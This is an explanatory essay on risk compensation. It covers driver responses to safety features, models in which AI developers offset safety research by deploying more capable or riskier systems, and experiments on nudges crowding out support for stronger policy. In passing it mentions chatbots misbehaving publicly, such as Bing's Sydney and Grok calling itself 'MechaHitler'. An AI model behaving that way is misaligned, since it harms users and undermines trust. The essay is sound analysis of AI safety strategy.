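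### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock braking systems (ABS) are a harder case. They stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer and usually stops sooner. ABS had a clear advantage on test tracks, and a German researcher, Langwieder, predicted from crash records that fitting it to every car in the country would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. Random assignment matters because people who choose to buy better brakes may already drive differently from other people. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the trial, in which the researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and then studied the drivers' behavior and attitudes. According to Evans, the taxis with ABS had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others,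 with no net change. The researchers identified six ways drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in certain conditions. Drivers were less careful on snow and ice than they should have been, even with the better brakes.

Compensation was therefore full when measured by the number of crashes. But the crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than the ones it prevented, so Evans concluded that it still reduced harm, though by less than expected. A claim that a safety measure "did nothing" can be wrong even if the number of crashes stays the same, because a driver who scrapes a bumper instead of having a serious crash is much better off.

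Later evidence on ABS is less clear. Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again* describes a study of 1,307 drivers which concluded that people with airbags and anti-lock brakes offset the benefits by being less vigilant. Carmakers objected that the sample was too small and that their own findings contradicted the study. The study also lacked the Munich trial's main strength, the random assignment of drivers to cars.

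### Do people return to a fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman. In his theory of *risk homeostasis*, each person has a target level of risk and keeps comparing it with the risk they feel they are taking, as a thermostat compares room temperature with its setting. If the car gets safer, they drive more dangerously until the risk they feel matches their target again. In the long run, *f* would be −1 for every measure except those that change the target. One of Wilde's examples of such a measure is rewarding drivers who haven't crashed.

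The usual example in the theory's favour is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, as nervous drivers took great care, but accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived risk, but not that they have a fixed target for it. Driving on the right is no more dangerous than driving on the left once everyone is used to it, so we'd expect the old accident rate to return whether or not people had such a target.

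Wilde also pointed out that road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, even though deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. Together, the figures imply that people were travelling about nine times as far. Some of the extra travel could be a kind of compensation, since people do more of an activity when it gets safer, but people also got richer. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, a 1998 rebuttal from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, O'Neill and Williams asked how drivers could hold the national death rate steady when few of them know it and each would have to respond to it by the right amount. They added that American deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18% after that.

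Their more basic objection is that even a perfectly rational driver has little reason to cancel out the whole benefit of an airbag by driving less carefully, because an airbag makes crashes less deadly but not much less unpleasant in other ways. Suppose an airbag halves the chance that a crash will kill you. To get back to your old risk of death, you'd have to have about twice as many crashes, and you'd still have to pay for the repairs.

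Some simulator evidence supports Wilde. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggested that earlier studies had failed to find full compensation because their drivers could not cancel the change in risk. When participants in their own study could do so, they overcompensated on specific driving behaviours. But drivers in a simulator are not at risk of dying, and overcompensating on particular behaviours isn't the same as returning to a fixed total level of risk.

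Vrolix reports another criticism, that the theory doesn't explain how people set their target or how anyone could measure it. If deaths fall after a new rule, a defender can always say that the target fell too, which makes the theory compatible with almost anything. The theory is wrong if it's read as predicting that measures like belts and airbags won't save lives in the long run.

### When drivers respond most

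Evans collected many other changes to cars and roads, and the response to them varied enormously:

| Change | What people did | Benefit used up |
|---|---|---|
| Protective beams inside car doors | Most didn't know the beams were there | Almost none |
| Studded tyres in Sweden | Took a curve faster, but were still less likely to skid | Some |
| A car with quicker acceleration | Pulled out into gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, when the car had gained them 0.50 seconds | About three-quarters |
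| Painted pedestrian crossings | Twice as many pedestrians were hit, relative to the number crossing | More than all |

How people respond to a safety measure depends largely on whether they notice it. O'Neill and Williams distinguish features that change what driving feels like, such as better brakes, headlights or handling, from features that matter only in a crash, such as airbags and stronger windscreens. Drivers feel better brakes every time they slow down, unlike a stronger windscreen. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* uses nearly the same pair of examples. Noticing a measure can be a problem if it barely works. Evans thought painted crossings made pedestrians feel secure without making drivers any more careful, which lowered perceived risk but not actual risk.

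People know when they are wearing a seat belt, yet they change their driving very little in response. This suggests that noticing a safety measure isn't enough, and that people must also have something to gain from driving differently. Most drivers already go about as fast as traffic, speed limits and their own nerves allow, and they gain little by arriving two minutes earlier. In *notes on risk compensation*, Trammell says that the evidence for a large effect is apparently especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, and names two studies, by Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and by Pope and Tollison (2010). He explains that driving slightly faster can make a racing driver much more likely to win. If fear of a crash is holding that driver back, a safer car will lead them to drive much faster.

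He puts airline pilots at the other extreme. Flying as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so once planes were safe enough for people to use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight.

To compensate for a safety measure, people must also be able to change what they do, and train passengers mostly can't. Driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, make this easier for drivers because they take over part of the driving and free the driver's attention for something else. By O'Neill and Williams's reasoning, these systems should lead to more compensation than airbags do, but we can't determine from that reasoning whether the compensation cancels a tenth of the benefit or most of it.

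The last condition is time. Swedish drivers took about a year to relax after the switch, so a trial that ended after a month would have made changing sides look like a large and lasting safety gain. Adjustment can also be quick, as Gibson and Crooks thought it was with brakes, because drivers learn something from every stop. They learn almost nothing from belts and airbags in normal use, which may be why the benefit of belt laws hasn't faded.

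A reasonable starting guess is that ordinary drivers compensate only partly for safety features, and hardly at all for those that matter only in a crash. For features that make the car perform better, compensation can cancel most of the safety benefit. It sometimes seems to make people less safe overall, but this is uncommon enough that anyone predicting it should be able to say what drivers gain or what they have misjudged.

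### Did belt laws delay stronger measures?

Belts could also have had an opportunity cost, if they made it harder to get airbags or lower speed limits.

In 1984 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but said it would drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed qualifying seat belt laws by April 1989. The rule was thus designed to let a weaker measure replace a stronger one. The states didn't meet the condition, so the requirement stayed.

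The evidence on speed limits comes from a 1999 government survey that Cohen and Einav quote. It found that legislators who supported road safety could usually win enough votes for only a limited number of safety measures per session, and that speed limits and child safety were among the issues competing for those votes. A belt bill could therefore delay a speed-limit bill to a later year. The survey doesn't cover how often this happened or whether the other bills eventually passed.

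Seat belt laws themselves are the best documented, and they came in a weak and a strong form. A primary law lets police stop a car because the driver is unbelted, while a secondary law lets them fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. Cohen and Einav found that secondary laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and primary laws by about 22. Counting the District of Columbia as a state, 42 states began with a secondary law, and the figures in Anderson and colleagues imply that 27 of them had moved to a primary law by 2019. States that upgraded reached about the same belt use as those that started with a primary law.

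Secondary seat belt laws, the weaker kind, didn't usually block primary ones, but they may have delayed them. California had a secondary law for seven years, from 1986 to 1993, and 15 states still had one in January 2022. We can't tell from these dates whether those states would otherwise have passed a primary law sooner or passed no law at all.

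## AI safety research and how far developers push capability

Most drivers would gain little by driving a safer car faster, but an AI developer may gain much more by building a more capable system, and fear of an accident may be what stops it. In *notes on risk compensation*, Trammell works out what extra safety research would do in that case. For example, training on human ratings makes AI models more reliable, and so may make some developers comfortable releasing more capable ones. He doesn't claim to know whether the effect is large for AI.

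### One developer with no rivals

In Trammell's model, an AI system either causes a catastrophe as soon as the developer deploys it or turns out to be safe. *C* stands for how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it, counted from the highest level that carries no risk at all. *S* is the amount of safety work people have done. Then:

chance of survival = exp(−*C* / *S*)

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Doubling *S* lets the developer double *C* at the same risk.

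The developer's utility, a number for how good it considers an outcome, is 0 if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if everyone survives. The constant *k* is how much better the developer considers life without the system than the catastrophe. So:

expected utility = (*C* + *k*) × exp(−*C* / *S*)

People outside the developer do the safety work first, and the developer then chooses *C*. The order matters because if the developer chose *C* first, later safety work could only help. One more unit of *C* raises the developer's utility by a fraction of about 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction of about 1/*S*. The developer raises *C* until these fractions are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is no larger than *k*, the developer stays at *C* = 0 and takes no risk.

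Suppose first that *k* = 0, so the developer considers life without the system as bad as the catastrophe. The developer then sets *C* equal to *S*, which fully offsets any added safety work and keeps the chance of survival at exp(−1), or 36.8%.

More plausibly, *k* is above 0. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the developer chooses *C* = 1 and the chance of survival is 60.7%. If safety researchers then doubled *S* to 4 and the developer changed nothing, survival would rise to 77.9%. But the developer would now choose *C* = 3, and survival would fall to 47.2%. On the scale Evans used for drivers, that is an *f* of about −1.8, well past full compensation. *C* triples because *C* + *k* has to double along with *S*, from 2 to 4, while *k* stays at 1.

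The developer ends up better off, as its expected utility rises from 1.21 to 1.89. A developer that judges the risk correctly can never lose from more safety work, because it could always leave *C* where it was. The extra safety work does harm only by the standards of someone who cares more about survival, relative to capability, than the developer does. One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that developers and safety researchers differ much in this way, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell thought their preferences differed too, but agreed that the disagreement about risk could matter more.

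Trammell compares *S* to an improvement in carrot farming. If carrots get cheaper, people will probably eat more carrots, but they may eat more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. In the model, carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. We call *S* safety work, but its effect is that each unit of capability reduces the chance of survival by less, so a developer may respond by building more capability. This effect doesn't depend on the exact formula. If the chance of survival is 1 − *C*²/*S* instead, and *k* = 0, survival stays at two-thirds for any *S*.

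### The U-shaped curve

So far *C* has had no upper limit. This isn't realistic, because at some point a more capable system costs more to build and run than it is worth, even to a developer with no safety worries. The table shows what happens with *k* = 1 if *C* can't go above 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | *C* with no limit | Survival | *C* with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
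| 2 | 1 | 60.7% | 1 | 60.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 47.2% | 3 | 47.2% |
| 6 | 5 | 43.5% | 3 | 60.7% |
| 10 | 9 | 40.7% | 3 | 74.1% |
| 30 | 29 | 38.0% | 3 | 90.5% |

With the limit, the curve is U-shaped: survival falls until *S* reaches 4 and then climbs, because a developer at the limit can't offset further increases in *S* by pushing capability higher. Survival doesn't return to its level at *S* = 2 until *S* reaches 6. Aviation has been through both halves of the curve. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

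Trammell concludes that compensation can be more than full under two conditions. The people who decide must prefer life without the system to the catastrophe (*k* above 0), and they must be getting far less out of the system than they would if safety were no concern. He illustrates the second condition with heroin, supposing that far fewer people use it than drink alcohol mainly because heroin is so dangerous, so a safer version could attract a great many new users.

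Even so, he expects compensation to be only partial in most cases. One or both conditions can fail, and developers take time to respond, so the risk is lower until they do. This delay also makes compensation hard to measure. A researcher who sees no rush to deploy in the month after publishing a safety paper can't conclude that there won't be one.

Collman and Shah left open how much extra risk a developer would take if it badly overestimated what safety research had achieved. The model also helps answer this. Take *k* = 1 again, and suppose research raises *S* from 2 to 2.5 while the developer believes it is now 4. The developer chooses *C* = 3, and survival falls from 60.7% to 30.1%. If it had known the true figure, survival would have fallen only to 54.9%. So Collman was right that a large misjudgement can turn a small problem into a big one. But the misjudgement does no damage if the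 developer already can't raise *C* any further. With *C* stuck at 3, research that raises *S* from 4 to 5 raises survival from 47.2% to 54.9%, even if the developer thinks *S* is now 100.

A developer that always believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is will take far more risk at every level of *S*. But with the original formula and no limit on *C*, this overconfidence doesn't change whether more safety work helps or hurts survival.

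### Were developers holding back?

Another commenter thought that Trammell's second condition failed for AI. As of 2024, this commenter saw no "meaningful restraint" from developers, who weren't giving up much for safety and perhaps never would. A developer already going as fast as it can won't speed up because its systems have become safer, so safety work reduces risk as intended.

Trammell mostly agreed about the present, but he thought there was a good chance that this would change. In his view, the systems of 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous, and fear of a catastrophe would hold developers back more once systems were both. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about this than anything either of them had at the time.

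The commenter also argued that if developers do hold back, the danger would come mainly from whichever developer was least worried, because that one would go ahead while the others waited. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. So the research could look beneficial in the situation where compensation is most worrying. This seems right for research that measures risk, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, but is less clear for a technique that simply makes models behave better.

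### Adding competition

Trammell models a developer with no rivals. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe built a model, usually called the safety-performance tradeoff model, in which several companies compete and each can get a more capable system by accepting more risk. Modeling Cooperation, which made an interactive version with Trager, introduces the model by asking readers to explain a hypothetical case. Safety researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

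The companies used the breakthrough to compete. A system with the same performance would now be safer, but any company that settled for that performance would lose to a rival that pushed further. In the model, this competition can cancel the whole safety benefit unless companies have reached a *performance boundary*, where further performance is too expensive to pursue. This is the same idea as Trammell's limit on *C*, and it has the same odd consequence that small safety improvements help most when companies don't care about safety. Those companies are already at the boundary, whereas somewhat careful companies still have room to become less careful.

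The two models differ on how easily safety research can raise total risk. In the competitive model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. In Trammell's model, a single developer more than offsets the safety gain under fairly ordinary assumptions, though the safety work also applies at every level of capability.

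*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states racing for a military technology. In each period, each state waits, deploys a weaker version it understands well, or deploys the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e*, between 0 and 1, measures *enmity*, or how much each state minds the other winning.

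Now suppose that researchers gradually make the powerful version safer. While it is still very dangerous, neither state uses it, so improving it doesn't change the total risk of disaster. At some point it becomes just safe enough to be worth the gamble, and the total risk jumps. After that, if the states don't switch strategy again, each improvement lowers the risk. Total risk is therefore lowest when the powerful version is either very dangerous or very safe. According to the published abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when competitors "are not deploying the riskiest technologies".

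States that are bitter enemies switch to the powerful version while it is still quite dangerous. More enmity never makes the race safer, but safety research starts to reduce the danger sooner, because the states that have switched have no more powerful version to move to.

Stafford and colleagues also found that the danger often comes from the state slightly behind the leader. A state with no chance of winning tends to give up, but one that is close enough to win by cutting corners on safety, and hostile enough to want to, will cut them. In that case, total risk falls if the trailing state catches up.

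### The dangerous valley

Even without rivals, a developer might accept more risk than other people would like, because it would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", its version of Krueger's ditch. Suppose that deploying a system would earn its developer £10 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost the developer £20 billion and everyone else £180 billion. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 50%, but when everyone's losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only if the chance is below 5%. The valley is the range between those two figures.

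If the chance of disaster is 60%, the developer does not release the system and nobody is hurt. If research cuts the chance to 30%, the developer releases it, with an expected loss of £60 billion for a gain of £10 billion. If research cuts the chance to 3%, the expected loss falls to £6 billion, which is less than the gain.

Guest and colleagues suggest ways to make the valley narrower or harder to enter. With a licensing system, a regulator could block a deployment that is worthwhile only for the developer. A "windfall clause" would require a developer to give away profits above some very high level, leaving it less to gain from a gamble. Tight security around a model also helps, since a thief might be more willing to deploy it than its owner. Guest and colleagues expect measures like these to work well enough for publicly funded alignment research to remain very beneficial overall.

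Guest and colleagues list the valley separately from what they call the false sense of security problem. Their example is Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in 2023, which misbehaved conspicuously. Microsoft could apparently have used existing training methods to make it behave better. Guest and colleagues thought it may have been good for the world that the company didn't, because those methods might not have worked on more capable systems, and the episode made many people aware of the problem while doing little harm. This is an argument from opportunity cost, because a better-behaved Sydney might have made strong rules for future systems less likely.

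### An experiment with a race

These models assume that people take more risk when they expect less harm from it. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested something close to this assumption with 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than the payments from the rounds.

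Unsafe choices also carried a private risk. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

| Maximum private risk | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Unsafe choices did not fall as private risk rose from 60% to 90%, which was the only comparison of risk levels that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model predicted. People in that group chose unsafe development about eight percentage points more often. The difference was only just significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in regressions that accounted for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups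 also differed in makeup, with about 69% of the 10% group from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

Even if we take the eight points at face value, they amount to very little compensation. In the 60% group, the average player would have faced a risk of about 33% on winning. If players had made the same choices with a maximum risk of 10%, that would have dropped to 5.6%. With the choices players actually made in the 10% group, it was 6.4%, so the extra unsafe choices offset about 3% of the reduction in risk.

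The opponent's previous choice seemed to matter more. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the title, that players who fell behind took more risks, is weaker because the effect was significant in only some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned the analyses behind either result. Everyone in the experiment also had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one.

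The result fits the restraint objection fairly well. Most choices were unsafe even when the risk was highest, which left less room for players to become more reckless when it fell. But a player could lose only a few pounds, and only the player who took the risk lost money in a setback. A company deciding whether to release a system that might kill people could respond to risk quite differently.

### Three arguments that are easy to confuse with this one

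Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a different case against safety work. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), they ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her get higher but won't save her, so it's kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They argue that AI is similar if we accept four premises:

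- A safety failure will happen at some point. (They count an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

This doesn't require anyone to take more risk. Suppose AI doubles in power every year whatever safety researchers do. If their work delays the first failure from year two to year five, the system that fails is eight times as powerful. In Trammell's model, by contrast, the harm comes entirely from the developer's decision to raise *C*.

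Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Others accept that a failure will come but hope to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues give much the same answer to both. They argue that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is increasingly hard to achieve, and that even if safety usually keeps up, it will sometimes fall behind, which is worse the more powerful AI has become.

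The remaining replies question whether we should focus on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but we should still do it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, and answer that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, because an early failure might prevent a later one. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on how people respond to a small disaster. The climber who falls from four feet can get up and start again, so withholding the chalk helps only if the fall stops her, teaches her something or at least sends her back to the ground each time. An accident with AI doesn't make the next system less powerful unless people respond to it.

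Another argument is about who adopts safety research. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, points out that using such research is optional unless governments require it ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). It argues that cautious developers adopt the new tests and safeguards, which slow them down, while reckless developers don't. Since a lead in AI attracts investment and helps a developer build the next system, the reckless developers pull ahead and end up with the most powerful systems, even though no developer has become more reckless.

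The author thinks the weakest premise is that caution slows a developer down, and concedes that customers and investors might prefer a safer company, or that reckless developers might adopt at least some of the research. The author proposes spending more on advocacy and policy, so that the same standards apply to everyone.

This argument conflicts with Trammell's to some extent. Uneven adoption does harm only if safety research burdens the developers who use it, while risk compensation requires the research to help them push capability further. A long series of tests before release may be a burden and a better training method may be an advantage, but it's hard to object to the same piece of work on both grounds.

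Outside safety work can also replace a developer's own. If a developer had planned to do two units of safety work and outsiders do one of them, it may do only one itself. *S* stays at 2 and the risk doesn't change. Trammell excludes this crowding out by assuming that his developer does no safety work. Crowding out alone can waste the outsiders' effort, but it raises the risk only if the developer cuts back by more than they contribute. Guest and colleagues think it is most likely for research that makes AI more useful as well as safer, because companies would pay for that research anyway. They advise governments and charities to fund work that reduces large risks and does little to increase sales.

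### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, returns to the compensation argument and emphasizes timing. Dai calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't deploy a system, or allow others to, until it was solved. An illegible problem is one they overlook or can't understand, so it doesn't stop them. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to deployment, so the system arrives sooner and there is less time to solve the illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

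When people asked for examples, he named helping terrorists build bioweapons as a problem that is legible to most AI companies. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because most readers won't see why a given example is a problem. He later listed some in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, including that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before we can safely rely on them for safety research.

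Several people replied that leaders don't stop even for problems they can see. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that his argument still works if we replace "legible" with "actually likely to hold up deployment". The revised argument is logical but may apply to few problems. The restraint objection still applies, because if hardly anything holds up deployment, solving a problem rarely brings deployment forward.

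Another commenter distrusted any argument of the form "if we improve this, people will respond badly, so we shouldn't improve it". The usual answer to such arguments is that good things are good. Dai replied that the case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The commenter saw a difference, because capability research directly builds something dangerous. The commenter worried more that the usual fixes for legible problems make illegible ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example. If so, those fixes do harm even if nobody deploys anything sooner.

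Dai's argument also leaves some reasons to work on legible problems. Legibility comes in degrees, and trying to solve a half-understood problem may be the best way to get other people to understand it. Dai mentions another counterargument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: some less legible problems, such as how to align systems much more capable than today's, may be impossible to solve without first learning to align current ones. Dai responded by asking whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

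One respondent suggested that safety researchers already accept most of this but disagree about which problems are legible to leaders. Many think the technical problems they work on are still obscure to executives and politicians but will become obvious by the time it matters, so it makes sense to have solutions ready. Dai is less confident that leaders will see the philosophical problems in time.

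### Which safety work is least exposed

Trammell ends by advising people who want to do safety work that developers won't cancel out. He recommends areas where it takes a long time to turn extra safety into extra capability. He also suggests work that people will underestimate, although this has limits because a developer can hardly use a safety technique without knowing about it.

His most useful suggestion is to make systems safer at the level of capability that developers were going to deploy anyway, but not at the higher levels they were afraid to deploy. In the earlier example, the developer with *k* = 1 and *S* = 2 chooses *C* = 1. If new research raises *S* to 4 for systems up to that level and does nothing for more capable ones, the developer's expected utility at *C* = 1 is 1.56, and it can't get more than 1.21 by going higher. So it stays at *C* = 1, and survival rises from 60.7%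 to 77.9%. When the research worked at every level, survival fell to 47.2%.

Trammell points out, however, that developers already do a lot of safety work on the systems they are about to release, so outside work on those systems is more likely to replace their own. Research on far more capable systems avoids that problem but is more exposed to risk compensation. Which problem matters more depends on how much safety work developers would do without help and how much fear is holding them back.

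He also recommends measures that don't make it less risky to add capability. Testing models and telling developers about dangers they have underestimated should make them more careful. A government could also limit *C* directly. With *k* = 1 and no limit, raising *S* from 2 to 10 lowers the chance of survival from 60.7% to 40.7%. If a rule keeps *C* at 1, the same safety work raises the chance of survival from 60.7% to 90.5%.

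## Experiments on small measures and support for stronger ones

A government is more likely to impose a limit like that if people want one, and a weak measure may make them want it less. Researchers have tested this kind of opportunity cost in experiments, mostly on climate policy. The strong measure is usually a carbon tax, which charges for emissions and so makes petrol, heating and other things more expensive. The weak one is often a *nudge*, which steers people towards an option but leaves them free to choose another. For example, a government can require electricity companies to put customers on a renewable plan unless they ask for a different one.

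The claim that nudges reduce support for taxes once had little evidence. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, a leading advocate of nudges, pointed out that the only reference given for it was an opinion piece by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* describes the experiment that Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho then designed to test the claim.

### A nudge alongside a carbon tax

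Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein published six experiments in 2019. In the first, 201 people recruited online read about the renewable default and a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and rated how effective and how painful each would be. They then imagined they were policymakers. Half chose between the tax and nothing, while the rest could choose the tax, the default, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% when it was the only option and 55% when the default was also available.

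The later experiments changed the description of the tax, the order of the questions or the people answering them. In the last three rows of the table, all participants could adopt both policies, but some decided on the tax first and others on the nudge first.

| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
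| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost to consumers | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Another test stressing the cost | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| One policy decided before the other | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| The same, with policy school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| The same, in a test of remedies | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell every time, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Three of the falls (63%, 38% and 60% in the last column) weren't statistically significant on their own. When the researchers pooled their climate experiments, the effect was 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), which researchers would usually call small to moderate. More than half of the policy school graduates said they had held a job in which they influenced public policy, and the effect was also significant among them.

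A nudge lowered support for the carbon tax only when it addressed the same problem as the tax. When the researchers instead offered some participants a nudge that enrolled employees in a pension plan, support for the tax stayed at 44%, so the effect wasn't just a dislike of adopting two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first didn't make people less willing to adopt a nudge on the same problem. A nudge also lowered support for a policy unrelated to climate. Support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, was 59% when people decided on it first and 41% when they had first considered a nudge to save for retirement.

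In the last experiment, the researchers told some people that the renewable default would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. Support for the tax was then 72%, compared with 60% among people who considered the nudge first without being told this. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised support to 73%. Carnegie Mellon University noted in its announcement that people who learned how little the nudge did were no less likely to support it.

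### Remembering one's own energy saving

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan began a national campaign to save electricity. Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) describes how Seth Werfel, a political scientist, used the campaign to test whether people who had acted themselves wanted the government to do less. He asked about 12,000 people in Japan whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half of them also filled in a checklist of things they did to save energy. The others saw either a description with no checklist or no information at all, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

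People who got the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, whatever their politics. Werfel later sent a checklist to about 200 people who hadn't received one the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes moved furthest against government action. His paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), draws on more than 14,000 participants and also reports larger effects among people who had done more. A checklist with only one, very easy action made no difference.

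The checklist reminded people of energy they had already saved, so the experiment didn't measure how the campaign itself affected support for the tax. Someone who turns down the air conditioning every summer without thinking about it may never feel that she has done enough. Werfel also warned against applying the result to people who devote their lives to environmental causes.

Werfel's result resembles risk compensation, because people who have taken one precaution seem to relax about another, but the experiment measured what people wanted the government to do, not how much energy they used afterwards. The checklist may have made the tax less likely, which is an opportunity cost. The same goes for the nudge experiments, in which people only imagined making policy. To show risk compensation, an experiment would have to find more dangerous conduct. Tiefenbeck and colleagues came a little closer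 to this in 2013, when they found that residents encouraged to use less water used more electricity. The residents' conduct changed, but saving water doesn't make using electricity any less harmful, and they probably didn't think it did.

### When companies offer the weak measure

A company that expects a strict law has a reason to offer something milder first. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether this works on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental laws. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach activists. Each group considered voluntary programmes by companies to restrain their own conduct, and the study measured how much government regulation people still wanted.

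Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules. This makes it harder to argue that only a poorly informed public responds this way, because the groups included activists and officials, who help decide whether anyone proposes a law at all. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined, which seems sensible because a law has more left to do if some companies are still polluting freely.

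When a weak measure works, some loss of support for a stronger one is reasonable. If a voluntary programme removes half of the pollution, a law that would have removed all of it can now remove only the remaining half. The programme does harm when support falls by more than its benefits justify. Companies have an incentive to bring this about, because the best programme for them is the cheapest one that prevents the law. Malhotra and colleagues describe this strategy as a source of corporate power, and people have similar worries about AI companies' safety pledges. But the strategy is hard to carry out, because it works best when the whole industry joins and each company would rather let the others pay for it.

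### Why support falls

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think nudges offer hope of a cheap solution. People want something done about climate change but would rather not pay much for it, so they are tempted to exaggerate what a nudge can do. Participants did generally rate the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The remedies also fit this explanation, since one made the nudge look less effective and the other made the tax look less expensive.

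Two results complicate this explanation. People who knew that the tax was more effective also became less willing to adopt it once the nudge was available, so mistaken beliefs can't be the only cause. Stressing the tax's cost made it much less popular, but the nudge reduced support for the tax by about 8 points whether or not the cost was stressed. If people were trying to avoid that cost, stressing it should have made the nudge more tempting.

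Werfel's results fit better with a belief that the problem is already being solved. People who had done more wanted less from the government, and one trivial action didn't change people's minds. Those who filled in the checklist also said that saving energy and protecting the environment shouldn't be a top national priority. But they may have felt that they had done their part, and Werfel says that people who felt they had done enough didn't want the government to make them do more. The difference matters in practice because learning that the problem is not nearly solved may change the minds of people who thought it was, while those who think they have done their fair share may only conclude that somebody else should do the rest.

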